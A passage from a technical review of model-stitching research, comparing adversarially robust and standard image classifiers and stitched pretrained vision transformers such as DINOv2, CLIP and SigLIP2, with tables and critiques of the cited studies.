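| Standard | Robust | Some robustness at the first cuts, failure from the middle on | Some robustness at the first cuts, clean accuracy alone after that |
| Robust | Standard | Fails in the first half, keeps the source's robustness at the last cuts | Clean accuracy partly recovered in the first half, robustness kept at the last cuts |

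The first row shows that two robust networks can exchange layers and stay robust if the stitch layer is trained for robustness, which the clean stitches had left open. This worked even though R1 and R2 come from different research groups and were trained with different methods. Even the self-stitches still shifted slightly from robustness towards clean accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that their simple adversarial training undoes some of the effect of the more sophisticated original methods.

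Since R1 is better than R2 on both measures, this experiment is also close to a test of "more is better" for robust networks. R2's self-stitches would be the baseline. At the last cut, the stitched network is almost identical to R1, so one would expect a gain there of up to about 4 points in clean accuracy and 5 in robust accuracy anyway. The comparison is informative at the middle cuts, but without figures one can't tell whether R1's layers do better there than R2's own.

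Similar patterns appeared with ResNet-50 and two other convolutional architectures, and on SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Balogh and Jelasity ran each of these additional experiments only once. MNIST differed slightly because a robust source preserved more robustness there than on the other datasets. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that attacks on MNIST mostly alter the black background, which a robust network can easily filter out in its early layers.

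### Failures that look like robustness

Where the table reports failure at α = 1, the robust accuracy was not zero. Balogh and Jelasity found that these stitched networks put most images into a single category. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so a useless network that gives every image the same answer is still right 10 percent of the time. Attacks can't change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 10 percent.

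A rough calculation shows why training at α = 1 ends up there. A network that gives each of the ten categories the same probability, regardless of the image, has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, with or without an attack. Suppose another stitch layer classifies clean images well, with loss c, but has a higher loss a on attacked ones. Training prefers it to the constant answer only if

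$$(1-\alpha)\,c+\alpha\,a<\ln 10\approx 2.30$$

At α = 1, the clean loss c drops out, and the attacked loss a has to be below 2.30. A successful attack can easily push it higher by making the network confidently wrong. At α = 0.5, the condition becomes a + c < 4.61, so with a clean loss of 0.3 the attacked loss can be as high as 4.3. This fits the finding that clean accuracy often returned at α = 0.5 while robustness stayed near zero. Clean accuracy didn't always return, especially when the target was standard and the cut was early. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that α = 0.5 is the better setting because, wherever any robustness could be preserved, it preserved about as much as α = 1.

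They attribute the practically identical results for two robust networks to attacked images having larger losses and so dominating training even at α = 0.5. That can't be the full explanation, because attacked images have even larger losses when a standard network is involved, and the choice of α matters a great deal there. More likely, two robust networks have a solution that is good on both kinds of image, and training finds it with either setting of α.

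### How each half can lose robustness

The two mixed pairings fail at opposite ends of the network. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the first few layers of a standard network preserve some robust features that later layers lose. They attribute the success of a robust source at late cuts to clustering, as they do for their stitches between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Some of this pattern follows from how a stitched network is built. Suppose that an attack on image x can give it nearly the same source activations as an image z from another category. Whatever stitch layer s one chooses, and whatever target follows,

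$$r(x+\delta)\approx r(z)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_{>\ell}\big(s(r(x+\delta))\big)\approx A_{>\ell}\big(s(r(z))\big)$$

The stitched network will give both images the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least one. Engstrom and colleagues found that such pairs are easy to construct for the last layers of a standard network. A standard source at a late cut should therefore ruin the robustness of any target. At early cuts, the target's remaining layers may still prevent this. Balogh and Jelasity cite evidence from Cianfarani and colleagues (2022) that attacked and clean images have similar representations in the early layers of even standard networks, which suggests that attacks take effect in later layers.

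When a robust source is stitched into a standard target, the target's layers can magnify small changes that get through the robust part. The stitched network could therefore lose its robustness even if the two representations fitted together perfectly on clean images. The risk is greater with an early cut, which leaves almost the whole network standard, than with a late cut, which leaves only a few standard layers.

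Balogh and Jelasity conclude that robust and standard networks differ most in the middle layers, where preprocessing is nearly complete but the categories are not yet well separated. The networks do differ, but the experiments are weak evidence that they differ most there. With a standard source, the curve shows the depth at which damage from an attack has become too great to repair, but that damage may have built up gradually over all the preceding layers. With a robust source, the curve depends on how many vulnerable layers follow the cut.

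### Inverting a stitched network

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether a stitched network inherits the invertibility that Engstrom and colleagues had discovered in robust networks. They joined the first six blocks of R1 to the last two of N1 with an adversarially trained stitch layer, then inverted the activations after the eighth block. Although N1 itself is not invertible, inverting the stitched network produced recognisable images, perhaps even better ones than inverting the intact R1.

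N1 contributed only two of the eight blocks, but these have the most channels and contain about three quarters of a ResNet-18's weights. They had learned to process a standard network's activations, yet they preserved detailed information about the image when they received robust ones. The inverted images were also reasonably recognisable when the last two blocks came from a network trained on house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 photographs, and when Balogh and Jelasity trained the stitch layer without an attack.

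So the fragile representation of a standard network need not come from its last layers. Those layers seem able to work with a representation that changes only when the picture visibly changes. However, Balogh and Jelasity judged the results by looking at a small random sample of images. Engstrom and colleagues had also measured how far an image must change before its representation matches another's. Repeating that measurement on the stitched networks would show how much of R1's stability remains after N1's layers.

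### Matching features instead of labels

All these stitch layers were trained on labels, and Balogh and Jelasity later found in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that such training can produce activations the target network never produces itself. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) revisited robust and standard networks in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* to see whether the 2023 results depended on the training criterion.

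They propose fitting the stitch layer to the target's own activations at the cut and at every later layer before the final classifier. If $A_{\ell\to t}$ denotes the target's layers after ℓ up to t, and m is the last layer before the classifier, the stitch layer minimises the average over the training images of

$$\sum_{t=\ell}^{m} c_t\,\frac{\big\lVert A_{\ell\to t}\big(s(r(x))\big)-A_{\le t}(x)\big\rVert}{\big\lVert A_{\le t}(x)\big\rVert}$$

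At t = ℓ, no layers lie between the cut and t, so the first term is ordinary feature matching. The other terms penalise a mismatch that grows as it passes through the target. The weights c sum to 1 and are equal by default. The division keeps layers with large activations from dominating. The formula contains no labels and excludes the target's final outputs, so that the stitch layer can't learn to exploit the classifier.

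Athanasiadis and colleagues trained new standard and robust ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks have a clean accuracy of about 94 percent, and the robust networks have a clean accuracy of about 85 percent and a robust accuracy of just under 41 percent. They compared their method with ordinary feature matching, task-loss training, and training the stitch layer to copy the target's output. They fitted the feature-matching layers on the full training set because they found that the usual shortcut of solving for them from 100 images made feature matching look worse than it is.

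On clean images alone, all four methods performed between the two intact networks. In the plot discussed, the stitched networks were trained on different datasets, so they should be harder to combine than Balogh and Jelasity's networks. This makes it less likely that stitching works on clean images only because the stitch layer learns from labels.

The methods gave different results under attack. Between two standard networks, the two methods that train on the final output produced some robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy, and this effect was strongest at α = 1. Balogh and Jelasity had already recognised such results as failures. Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude more broadly that these methods can create a false alignment between networks that lack the property in question. Both kinds of feature matching produced robustness only if at least one of the networks was robust.

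In a related test, a small marker for each category was added to the images used to train the stitch layer. Neither network had seen these markers. Stitch layers trained on the final output learned to rely on the markers and did worse on images without them. Stitch layers trained by feature matching were much less affected, although they also used the markers in some pairings where the networks had little in common.

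The exception was a standard source stitched into a robust target with α = 1, where both kinds of feature matching left the stitched network at chance accuracy at the last cut. This may be because the standard source misclassifies attacked images that the robust target classifies correctly. The stitch layer then has to learn, for instance, to map the source's activations for a cat to the target's activations for a dog, which is wrong for every unaltered image.

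### What the two networks ignore

Athanasiadis and colleagues revised the paper for the 2026 ICML conference, under the title *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. The new version responds to Smith and colleagues' finding that networks with different cues can pass the stitching test. Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that ordinary stitching measures only forward compatibility, which means that a stitch layer can align two representations well enough to solve the task. They also require backward compatibility. If two inputs look the same to one network at the cut, they should look the same to the other:

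$$r(x')\approx r(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_{\le\ell}(x')\approx A_{\le\ell}(x)$$

The test described earlier for SimCLR checks for this. It inverts the source's representation of an ordinary image x to get x′, as Engstrom and colleagues did, and trains the stitch layer on such inputs to copy the target. If x shows a dog and the target responds to x′ differently than to x, the stitch layer learns to connect the source's activations for a dog with the target's response to x′, and the stitched network fails on real images of dogs.

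With this method, robust and standard networks appeared less similar than they had with ordinary stitching. Two robust networks agreed more than any other pairing, a difference that ordinary stitching had missed. Athanasiadis and colleagues plot the agreement rates but don't list the values. They report the same ordering for convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and similar conclusions on a 100-category version of ImageNet, where they tested only four cuts instead of seven because the attacks required so much compute. The best way to fit the stitch layer varied between architectures. Matching features at all later layers did well in convolutional networks, but copying the target's output generally gave higher agreement in the small vision transformer.

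Engstrom and colleagues' experiments suggest why robust pairs do best. Suppose someone alters a picture of a ship until the source network represents it like a dog. With a robust source, the picture becomes recognisable as a dog, and a robust target, which also responds to visible features, will treat it as one. With a standard source, the picture still looks like a ship. A robust target will probably respond to the ship, and there is no particular reason to expect patterns made for the source to mislead a second standard network. The result for a robust source and a standard target is less clear, because the altered picture may lack fine patterns that the target relies on.

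The result is partly built into the test, because the inputs constructed for a standard source closely resemble adversarial examples, and robust networks are trained to treat such inputs as a person would. The test shows that robust networks are more alike in what they ignore, which ordinary stitching can't show, but not that they are more alike in the features they use on unaltered photographs.

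### Which of the 2023 conclusions hold

Balogh and Jelasity's finding about clean accuracy holds in the practical sense that a standard network can classify photographs using a robust network's early layers, and vice versa. This is more convincing than it was in 2023 because feature matching also works. Their stronger wording, that the representations are "functionally similar" in terms of accuracy, is harder to defend because the two networks agree only on ordinary images and respond differently to many inputs outside the test set.

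The best-supported finding is that robust networks are compatible with each other. It appears under adversarial stitching and again in the invariance-aware test, with different networks and a different measure. The finding that joining two standard networks can't make them robust also holds. Where the score seemed to contradict this, the cause was how the stitch layer was trained.

The claim that the last layers of any two networks are interchangeable needs the most qualification. It is based on stitch layers trained on the task, and such a layer can match the clusters in late representations to almost any set of labels. Robustness is somewhat more informative than clean accuracy here, because the standard network's last layers must sort the clusters correctly even when an attack has moved the activations. But the robust source network has already limited how far an attack can move them,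 so the result may be due more to the source than to any similarity between the two networks' last layers.

Neither study shows whether a better robust network's early layers improve a worse robust network, a question that the experiments on data and training time raised for standard networks. R1 and R2 would be suitable for testing this, with stitch layers trained at α = 0.5 and the controls for a stronger source described earlier. A gain in clean accuracy alone would not be enough evidence, since a single stitch layer can raise clean accuracy by reducing robustness.

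## Whether robust training makes different architectures agree

In the experiments on robust and standard networks, both halves of a stitched network had the same architecture, and pairs of robust networks were the most compatible. In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. They also report that networks of different architectures are less similar than the usual measures suggest, and that a robust network's representations overlap asymmetrically with those of standard networks.

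*Uncovering Universal Features* (2021) anticipated this claim in a study of attacks designed to make a network give a particular wrong answer. An attack created on one network was much more likely to fool another if the first network was slightly robust, even when one was convolutional and the other a transformer. The paper suggests that slightly robust networks share features with all other networks trained on the same data.

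### Separating features that occur together

Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, explains the problem with the usual measures using two imagined networks. One has a unit that detects cat ears, and the other has a unit that detects cat tails. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so the two units' activations are correlated and the networks score as similar under CKA, even though the units detect different features.

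To separate such features, Jones and colleagues use inversion, the procedure with which Engstrom and colleagues recovered images from robust representations. Let f and g be the activations of two networks just before their final classifiers:

1. Pick a photograph t, for instance of a cat, and a seed image s from another category, for instance a toucan.
2. Change the pixels of s by gradient descent until f gives nearly the same activations as for t.
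3. Repeat this for many pairs to get a set of altered images.
4. Show the altered images to both networks and compute the CKA between their activations.

Jones's code runs the gradient descent for 2,000 steps, with practically no limit on how far the image may change. If f detects only tails, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail. This image has no ears for an ear-detecting network to detect, so the similarity score drops. The seed has to come from another category because a second cat would already have ears.

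Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on altered ones. The more robust a network was, the more it resembled every other network, including standard ones.

The toucan example describes robust networks better than standard ones. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) includes examples where images altered for standard networks look almost the same as the seed image, as Engstrom and colleagues had also found. Two standard networks could both rely on ears and tails in ordinary photographs and still get a low score, because each also responds to faint patterns of its own. The low score is good evidence that the networks can be fooled in different ways, but weaker evidence that they normally use different features.

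Jones and colleagues also stitched networks together at the penultimate layer, where only the target's classifier remains. As with the self-supervised networks, stitching here amounts to a linear probe, so a good result requires only an accurate source. A ResNet-18 target is a partial exception on ImageNet. Its classifier receives only 512 activations for 1,000 categories, so the stitch layer and classifier together can't represent every possible linear classifier. The altered images are better evidence for the claim about architectures, since accuracy alone isn't enough to pass that test.

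### Shared invariances and other objectives

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, proposed a similar test at the same time, called STIR. They start from random pixels and alter them until f represents the result like an ordinary image. Jones describes the two metrics as the same, but they compare different activations. With X for the ordinary images and X̃ for the altered ones, the definitions are

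$$\text{Jones and colleagues: }\ \text{CKA}\big(f(\tilde X),\,g(\tilde X)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{STIR: }\ \text{CKA}\big(g(X),\,g(\tilde X)\big)$$

STIR measures whether g also treats the two sets of images as alike, and doesn't require f and g to represent them in the same way. Nanda and colleagues computed it for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10:

| Pair | STIR in each direction | CKA on ordinary images | Same answer on altered images |
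|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.967 | 52% and 35% |
| Two robust networks | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.937 | 89% and 90% |
| Images altered for the robust network, shown to the standard one | 0.509 | 0.536 | 56% |
| Images altered for the standard network, shown to the robust one | 0.405 | 0.536 | 14% |

By ordinary CKA, the robust pair is slightly less similar than the standard pair. The difference appears only on altered images. In the last two rows, the standard network handles images made for the robust network better than the robust network handles images made for the standard one, an asymmetry similar to the one Jones and colleagues report. This makes sense if robust networks respond mainly to visible content, which standard networks also use.

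However, the networks within each of the first two pairs differ only in their starting weights, so these figures don't show the effect of architecture. Nanda and colleagues also searched for the worst case, images that one network represents the same way and the other represents as differently as possible. On these images, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the robust one. So even two robust networks with the same architecture represent some images very differently, though it takes a deliberate search to find them. Networks trained with different robust losses had only moderate STIR scores despite similar robustness.

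Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, varied the training objective instead. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using SimCLR's contrastive loss, a contrastive loss that uses labels, or ordinary supervised training. After standard, non-adversarial training, the networks were very dissimilar by CKA beyond the lower layers, but adversarial training made them much more alike.

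Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that the networks converge on universal representations regardless of objective, but their evidence consists of CKA heatmaps. The caption of the key comparison refers to representations of attacked images. Attacks change a standard network's activations far more than a robust one's, and this alone could make standard networks look dissimilar.

Robust training also made the layers within each network more alike. Cianfarani and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Understanding Robust Learning Through the Lens of Representation Similarities* that the layers of robust networks are less specialised. Some of the similarity between robust networks may therefore arise because their layers are less specialised.

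### The 2025 re-test

In October 2025, Klabunde and colleagues raised three objections to the 2022 study. It focused on representations and neglected predictions, which show more directly whether networks behave alike. Much of its evidence came from CKA, which has known weaknesses; for example, a few images can dominate its scores. It also used only ImageNet.

They therefore compared predictions as well as penultimate-layer activations and added three measures to CKA. Procrustes similarity finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of activations. Jaccard similarity counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Representation topology divergence compares the topology of the two sets of activations, such as how their points connect into clusters.

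All the networks are convolutional. Klabunde and colleagues compared them at equal ε, which here limits the Euclidean length of the whole alteration rather than the change to each colour value. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, ε = 3 corresponds to about 2/255 per colour value if the change is spread evenly.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet100 (100 categories) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 7 | 4 | 7 |
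| Highest ε in training | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Similarity on ordinary images | Rises with robustness | Significant trend only for Jaccard | Significant trend only for Jaccard |
| Similarity on altered images | Rises with robustness | Rises with robustness | Rises with robustness |

The result of Jones and colleagues therefore holds on ImageNet and doesn't depend on CKA. It also extends to the other datasets on altered images, but not on ordinary ones. The failure on ImageNet100 is less informative than the other failure, because the ImageNet100 networks were already very similar without robust training, which left little room for similarity to rise, and four architectures give only six pairs.

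The CIFAR-10 networks were much less similar, but some had also trained poorly. A standard ResNet-18 reached 93.2 percent accuracy, while the much larger Wide ResNet-50-4 reached only 82.5 percent and ResNeXt-50 81.5 percent. At ε = 1, ResNeXt-50 fell to 57.5 percent. Networks with such uneven accuracy might differ for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The altered images may not be comparable with those of the 2022 study either. The appendix to the re-test describes changing each seed image in three steps, while Jones's code takes 2,000. If the three are gradient descent steps, many of the images may be far from a match.

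The seven architectures also cover a narrow range. Five are ResNets or close relatives, and of the other two, DenseNet-161 has connections that skip layers and only VGG-16 does not. Nanda and colleagues found that networks with residual connections tend to share more invariances with each other, so agreement among these seven may not extend to very different designs such as transformers.

### Predictions do not converge in the same way

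If robust networks were universal in a strict sense, they should also give the same answers. Klabunde and colleagues found that, on ordinary images, two networks chose the same category less often as robustness increased. Their full probabilities showed no sign of convergence either. On altered images, however, agreement rose with robustness.

The fall is harder to interpret than it looks, because robust networks make more mistakes, and two networks can be wrong in many different ways. If two networks with accuracies p and q made their mistakes independently on a task with C categories, their expected agreement would be

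$$pq+\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{C-1}$$

The standard ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 are 75.8 and 77.4 percent accurate on ImageNet, which gives an expected agreement of about 59 percent. At ε = 3, they are 62.8 and 66.1 percent accurate, and the expected agreement is about 42 percent. Agreement could therefore fall by 17 points without the networks classifying images any less similarly.

Klabunde and colleagues reply that lower accuracy doesn't force agreement down, since the highest possible agreement is still well above what they observed. They are right, as the maximum for the robust pair in the example is about 97 percent. But their appendix reports that agreement rises relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values. They give this result little weight because the lowest value is unrealistic. It is safest to conclude only that robust networks' predictions remain far from universal,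 without claiming that robust training makes them agree less.

For the most robust ImageNet networks, representations were more similar by three of the four measures on images where the predictions disagreed. Jaccard similarity was lower on those images, but by less than one neighbour in ten. So the disagreement doesn't come from a group of images that the networks represent differently.

Klabunde and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier, the final layer, in each of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new linear one. They trained it for 30 epochs on ordinary training images and left everything below it unchanged. The new classifiers were less accurate and lost some robustness, but they agreed with each other more than the original classifiers of either the robust or the standard networks did. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed badly.

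Their explanation is that lower layers settle before higher ones, so the original classifiers receive similar activations only late in training and don't have time to converge. Another possible explanation is that the original classifiers learned from attacked images, which differed for each network, whereas the new classifiers all learned from the same clean images. Retraining the classifiers on attacked images would test this. One would also need to retrain the classifiers of standard networks, since a common training procedure might raise their agreement too. Either way, the gain shows that robust networks have more information in common than their original predictions suggest.

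### A better objective or a tighter constraint

Robust networks could agree because adversarial training teaches them better features, or because it leaves them fewer features to choose from. Jones and colleagues lean towards the latter when they call robust training a "strong prior constraint" on what a network can learn. A simple model shows that such a constraint could be enough. Suppose two networks each pick k features at random from n equally useful ones. The expected share of one network's features that the other also uses is

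$$\frac{k}{n}$$

If two networks each learn 20 out of 100 possible features at random, on average 20 percent of the features one learns are also learned by the other. If adversarial training rules out 60 of the 100 as too fragile and each network still learns 20, the average overlap rises to 50 percent, although none of the remaining features has improved.

The accuracy figures fit this account. From ε = 0 to ε = 3, all seven ImageNet architectures lose between 8 and 17 points of clean accuracy, while their representations become more alike. The "more is better" prediction is about networks that agree because they have become better at the task, but these networks have become worse at it on ordinary photographs. Networks can also share invariances without being good at the task. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network that gives every input the same output shares all the invariances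 of any other network.

There is also a case that robust training is a better objective. Robust networks perform better under attack, and Engstrom and colleagues argue that their representations behave more as high-level features should, because images with similar representations also look alike. Training for slight robustness (ε = 0.25) lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.7 points on ImageNet and raises it by 0.3 on ImageNet100. Nanda and colleagues also found that more training data increased shared invariance, with diminishing returns, a result that a tighter constraint doesn't obviously explain.

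On balance, a tighter constraint better explains most of the convergence at high ε. It accounts for the loss of accuracy and for similarity rising most consistently on altered images, which test what a network ignores. It is also compatible with the networks making different predictions, because networks limited to the same features can still weigh them differently.

Two experiments could better separate the explanations. The first would impose a constraint unrelated to attacks, such as training different architectures on photographs without colour or fine detail. If these networks became as similar as robust networks with the same clean accuracy, restricting the available features would be enough to explain the similarity. The second would keep ε fixed and improve the networks with more data or longer training. If similarity then rose with both clean and robust accuracy, and by more than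 in standard networks given the same extra training, that would give some support to the explanation that robust training is a better objective.

Stitching could add to the second experiment if the cuts were in the middle layers, where the result isn't just a linear probe. The source would be a robust network with higher clean and robust accuracy than a robust target of a different architecture, with the same ε for both. If the source's early layers raised both of the target's accuracies more than those of an equally strong network with the source's architecture did, the gain would come from better features rather than from a stricter limit on which features the network may use.

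## Large pretrained vision and language models

Most of the networks compared so far learned from the same images as their partners, but large pretrained models usually differ in their training data and objectives, and some also learn from text. Mai and colleagues stitched four such vision models together. One of them, CLIP, did well as a target but badly as a source.

### Four models and a satellite task

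DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from images alone, by self-distillation like the original DINO. CLIP learned from about 400 million images with captions. Its objective pulls an image's representation towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. SigLIP2 has a similar matching objective and also learned to write captions and predict masked parts of images.

All four models are vision transformers with 24 layers. Mai and colleagues gave DINOv2 and CLIP, which use patches 14 pixels wide, images of 336 by 336 pixels. They gave DINOv3 and SigLIP2, which use patches 16 pixels wide, images of 384 by 384 pixels. Every model therefore has a 24-by-24 grid of patches, so if stitching fails, the cause can't be the mismatched resolution that complicated Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments.

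The stitch layer is more powerful than the usual linear map. It is a two-layer perceptron, applied to each token h separately:

$$s(h)=W_2\,\max(0,\;W_1h+b_1)+b_2$$

The maximum sets negative values to zero, which makes the map nonlinear. The cuts come at the same depth in both models, after layer 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 or 22.

The main test is fMoW (Functional Map of the World), a collection of satellite photographs sorted by land use, such as airfields, ports and hospitals. Mai and colleagues used a balanced subset with 62 categories, 14,260 training images and 1,612 test images, so one percentage point is about 16 test images. As a baseline, they trained a linear classifier on each intact model's final features. Accuracy was 53.5 percent for SigLIP2, 50.0 for DINOv3, 46.7 for DINOv2 and 46.4 for CLIP.

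### Why labels alone fail at early cuts

With DINOv2 as the source, SigLIP2 as the target and a cut after layer 2, training on the task loss reached only 25.1 percent accuracy, less than half of SigLIP2's own. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, because the error signal from the classifier must pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitch layer, which starts from random weights.

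Their solution is to begin with final feature matching, which fits the stitch layer to the target's last activations. If A is the target without a classifier, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\lVert A_{>\ell}(s(r(x_i)))-A(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

This is close to the last term of the sum that Athanasiadis and colleagues use, and it needs no labels. A second stage then trains the stitch layer on the task loss. The table gives the accuracy in percent for DINOv2 into SigLIP2:

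| Training of the stitch layer | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Feature matching at the cut, then task loss | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Final feature matching, then task loss | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 55.8 instead of 59.8 for the last row at layer 6.)

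The long path through frozen layers can't be the whole explanation, because final feature matching sends its error signal along the same path. But final feature matching provides much more guidance, since a label specifies only one of 62 categories, while the target's final features include a vector for each of 576 patches.

A bad starting point doesn't fully explain the failure of task-loss training either. A stitch layer fitted by feature matching at the cut reached 49.4 percent accuracy at layer 2 when only a linear classifier was trained on top. Task-loss training from that starting point lowered accuracy to 33.1 percent. Overfitting to the 14,260 training images or overly large training steps could have caused the drop.

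Even the two-stage method doesn't produce a gain at layer 2 when DINOv2 is the source. The stitched model reached 51.7 percent, 1.8 points below intact SigLIP2, although Mai and colleagues write that their stitched models consistently beat the linear classifiers on both parents. With SigLIP2 as the source, the method reached 53.8 percent at layer 2, 7 points above intact DINOv2 but about level with intact SigLIP2.

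### What remains after the self-stitch control

At layer 22, the stitched models score far higher than the intact models they combine. SigLIP2 stitched into DINOv2 scores 72.2 percent, compared with 46.7 for intact DINOv2, but most of this 25.5-point gain doesn't require a second model. DINOv2 alone with the same stitch layer, trained in the same way, scores 69.9 percent, a gain of 23.2 points. SigLIP2 stitched to itself scores 68.9 percent, and DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP2 scores 71.8.

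Both stitched models beat both controls, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. Mai and colleagues conclude that stitching combines complementary strengths of the two models. The differences are small for a test set of this size. SigLIP2 into DINOv2 was right on 163 images that the DINOv2 control got wrong, and wrong on 126 that the control got right. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. For DINOv2 into SigLIP2, the corresponding counts are 131 and 100. The 3 percent figure doesn't account for variation between training runs, which could be as large as the differences between models. The paper gives one figure per combination and no error bars.

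Results on other tasks make chance a less likely explanation. The table gives accuracy at layers 14 and 22 on a set of moth and butterfly species from iNaturalist and on photographs of aircraft models. ADE20K tests segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, and its score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Source and target | Species | Aircraft | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
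| DINOv2 into itself | 81.5 / 91.2 | 79.3 / 91.2 | 35.4 / 50.9 |
| SigLIP2 into itself | 88.5 / 87.3 | 88.1 / 89.3 | 44.5 / 50.5 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 89.1 / 92.8 | 87.6 / 92.4 | 44.9 / 51.2 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 88.9 / 91.9 | 89.0 / 91.0 | 49.0 / 51.4 |

The stitched models beat both controls in ten of these twelve comparisons. Both exceptions are on aircraft, where one stitched model falls short by 0.5 points at layer 14 and the other by 0.2 points at layer 22. Most of the gains at layer 22 are below 2 points.

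The controls are less reliable at early cuts. A self-stitch can match the final features perfectly by passing the activations on unchanged. But at layer 6 on fMoW, the DINOv2 control reached only 41.5 percent, 5 points below the linear classifier on intact DINOv2, and the SigLIP2 control was 3 points below its own baseline. The second stage of training evidently reduced accuracy there, so beating these controls at layer 6 means little.

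### CLIP as source and as target

If a stronger source improves a weaker target, exchanging the two should have the opposite effect. CLIP provides the best test of this because it is the weakest of the four models on fMoW. The supplement gives these accuracies in percent:

| Source | Target | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CLIP | 48.5 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
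| DINOv2 | DINOv2 | 41.5 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| DINOv2 | CLIP | 54.1 | 68.1 | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP2 | CLIP | 59.8 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 71.9 |
| CLIP | DINOv2 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| CLIP | SigLIP2 | 48.3 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 62.9 |

At layers 18 and 22, performance clearly depends on which model supplies the early layers. SigLIP2's first 18 layers stitched to CLIP's last six reach 73.2 percent, 13.6 points more than CLIP stitched to itself and 3.8 more than SigLIP2 stitched to itself. When CLIP supplies the early layers, the stitched models score 4 to 6 points below SigLIP2 stitched to itself, but still above CLIP stitched to itself.

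Mai and colleagues explain this by treating the source as an encoder. A weak encoder may discard information that the task needs, and the target's later layers can't recover it, however good they are. Even a weak model's later layers can produce good answers if a strong encoder has kept that information. They compare this to object detection, where a better backbone reliably improves the result with the same decoder.

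The argument resembles a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. For an image X with label Y, no function g applied to the source's activations can increase what they reveal about the label:

$$I\big(Y;\,g(r(X))\big)\le I\big(Y;\,r(X)\big)$$

Here I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. Taken literally, the inequality barely constrains real networks, because two different photographs almost never produce exactly the same activations. The activations probably still contain the information, but in a form that neither the stitch layer nor the frozen later layers can use.

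CLIP seems to become a bad source only after about layer 14. Stitching its first 14 layers into the stronger models beats their self-stitches, by 6.1 points for DINOv2 and 6.9 for SigLIP2. CLIP's own self-stitch falls from 63.1 percent at layer 14 to 59.6 percent at layer 18, so whatever makes CLIP weak on satellite images seems to happen mostly between those layers. This supports the encoder explanation, but only for the later part of CLIP.

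Whether CLIP is the weaker model depends on where one measures. The linear classifier on CLIP's final features is only 0.3 points behind the one on DINOv2's, or about five test images. CLIP's self-stitch is better than DINOv2's at layers 6 and 14, but 9 points worse at layers 18 and 22.

Late cuts favour the better source, as in other stitching experiments, and at layer 22 the target supplies only two layers. The experiments with all four models confirm this pattern. The table gives the accuracy at layer 22, with the self-stitch controls in bold. Mai and colleagues report no stitches between CLIP and DINOv3.

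| Source | DINOv2 as target | DINOv3 as target | SigLIP2 as target | CLIP as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | **69.9** | 70.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| DINOv3 | 72.0 | **69.0** | 72.4 | – |
| SigLIP2 | 72.2 | 69.3 | **68.9** | 71.9 |
| CLIP | 64.0 | – | 62.9 | **60.7** |

Changing the target moves the accuracy by no more than 3.4 points, while replacing CLIP with any other source adds at least 5.9.

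### Different or better

Every source in this table does worst with its own later layers. The same is true at layer 14, where the gains also go in both directions. DINOv2 raises CLIP from 63.1 to 68.1 percent there, although DINOv2 has the lower self-stitch accuracy. If stronger sources caused the gains, one partner should gain and the other should lose. In the middle of these models, accuracy therefore depends more on whether the partner is a different model than on how strong it is.

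Mai and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge. When the two controls disagreed about an image, the stitched models were right more often than wrong, and they correctly classified some images that both controls had missed. On fMoW, their predictions mostly matched the source's. On the species images, where DINOv2 was clearly the better control at layer 22, their predictions mostly matched DINOv2's, whether it was the source or the target.

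The training method may be another reason. Final feature matching trains the stitch layer to match the target's final features on thousands of satellite images, so the target contributes through the training signal as well as through its later layers. A self-stitch gains no new information from this stage because it is matched to its own model's features. A fairer control would put the stitch layer inside the source alone and train it to match the target's final features before the task-loss stage. If this control did as well as the stitched model, the target's later layers would not be needed for the gain.

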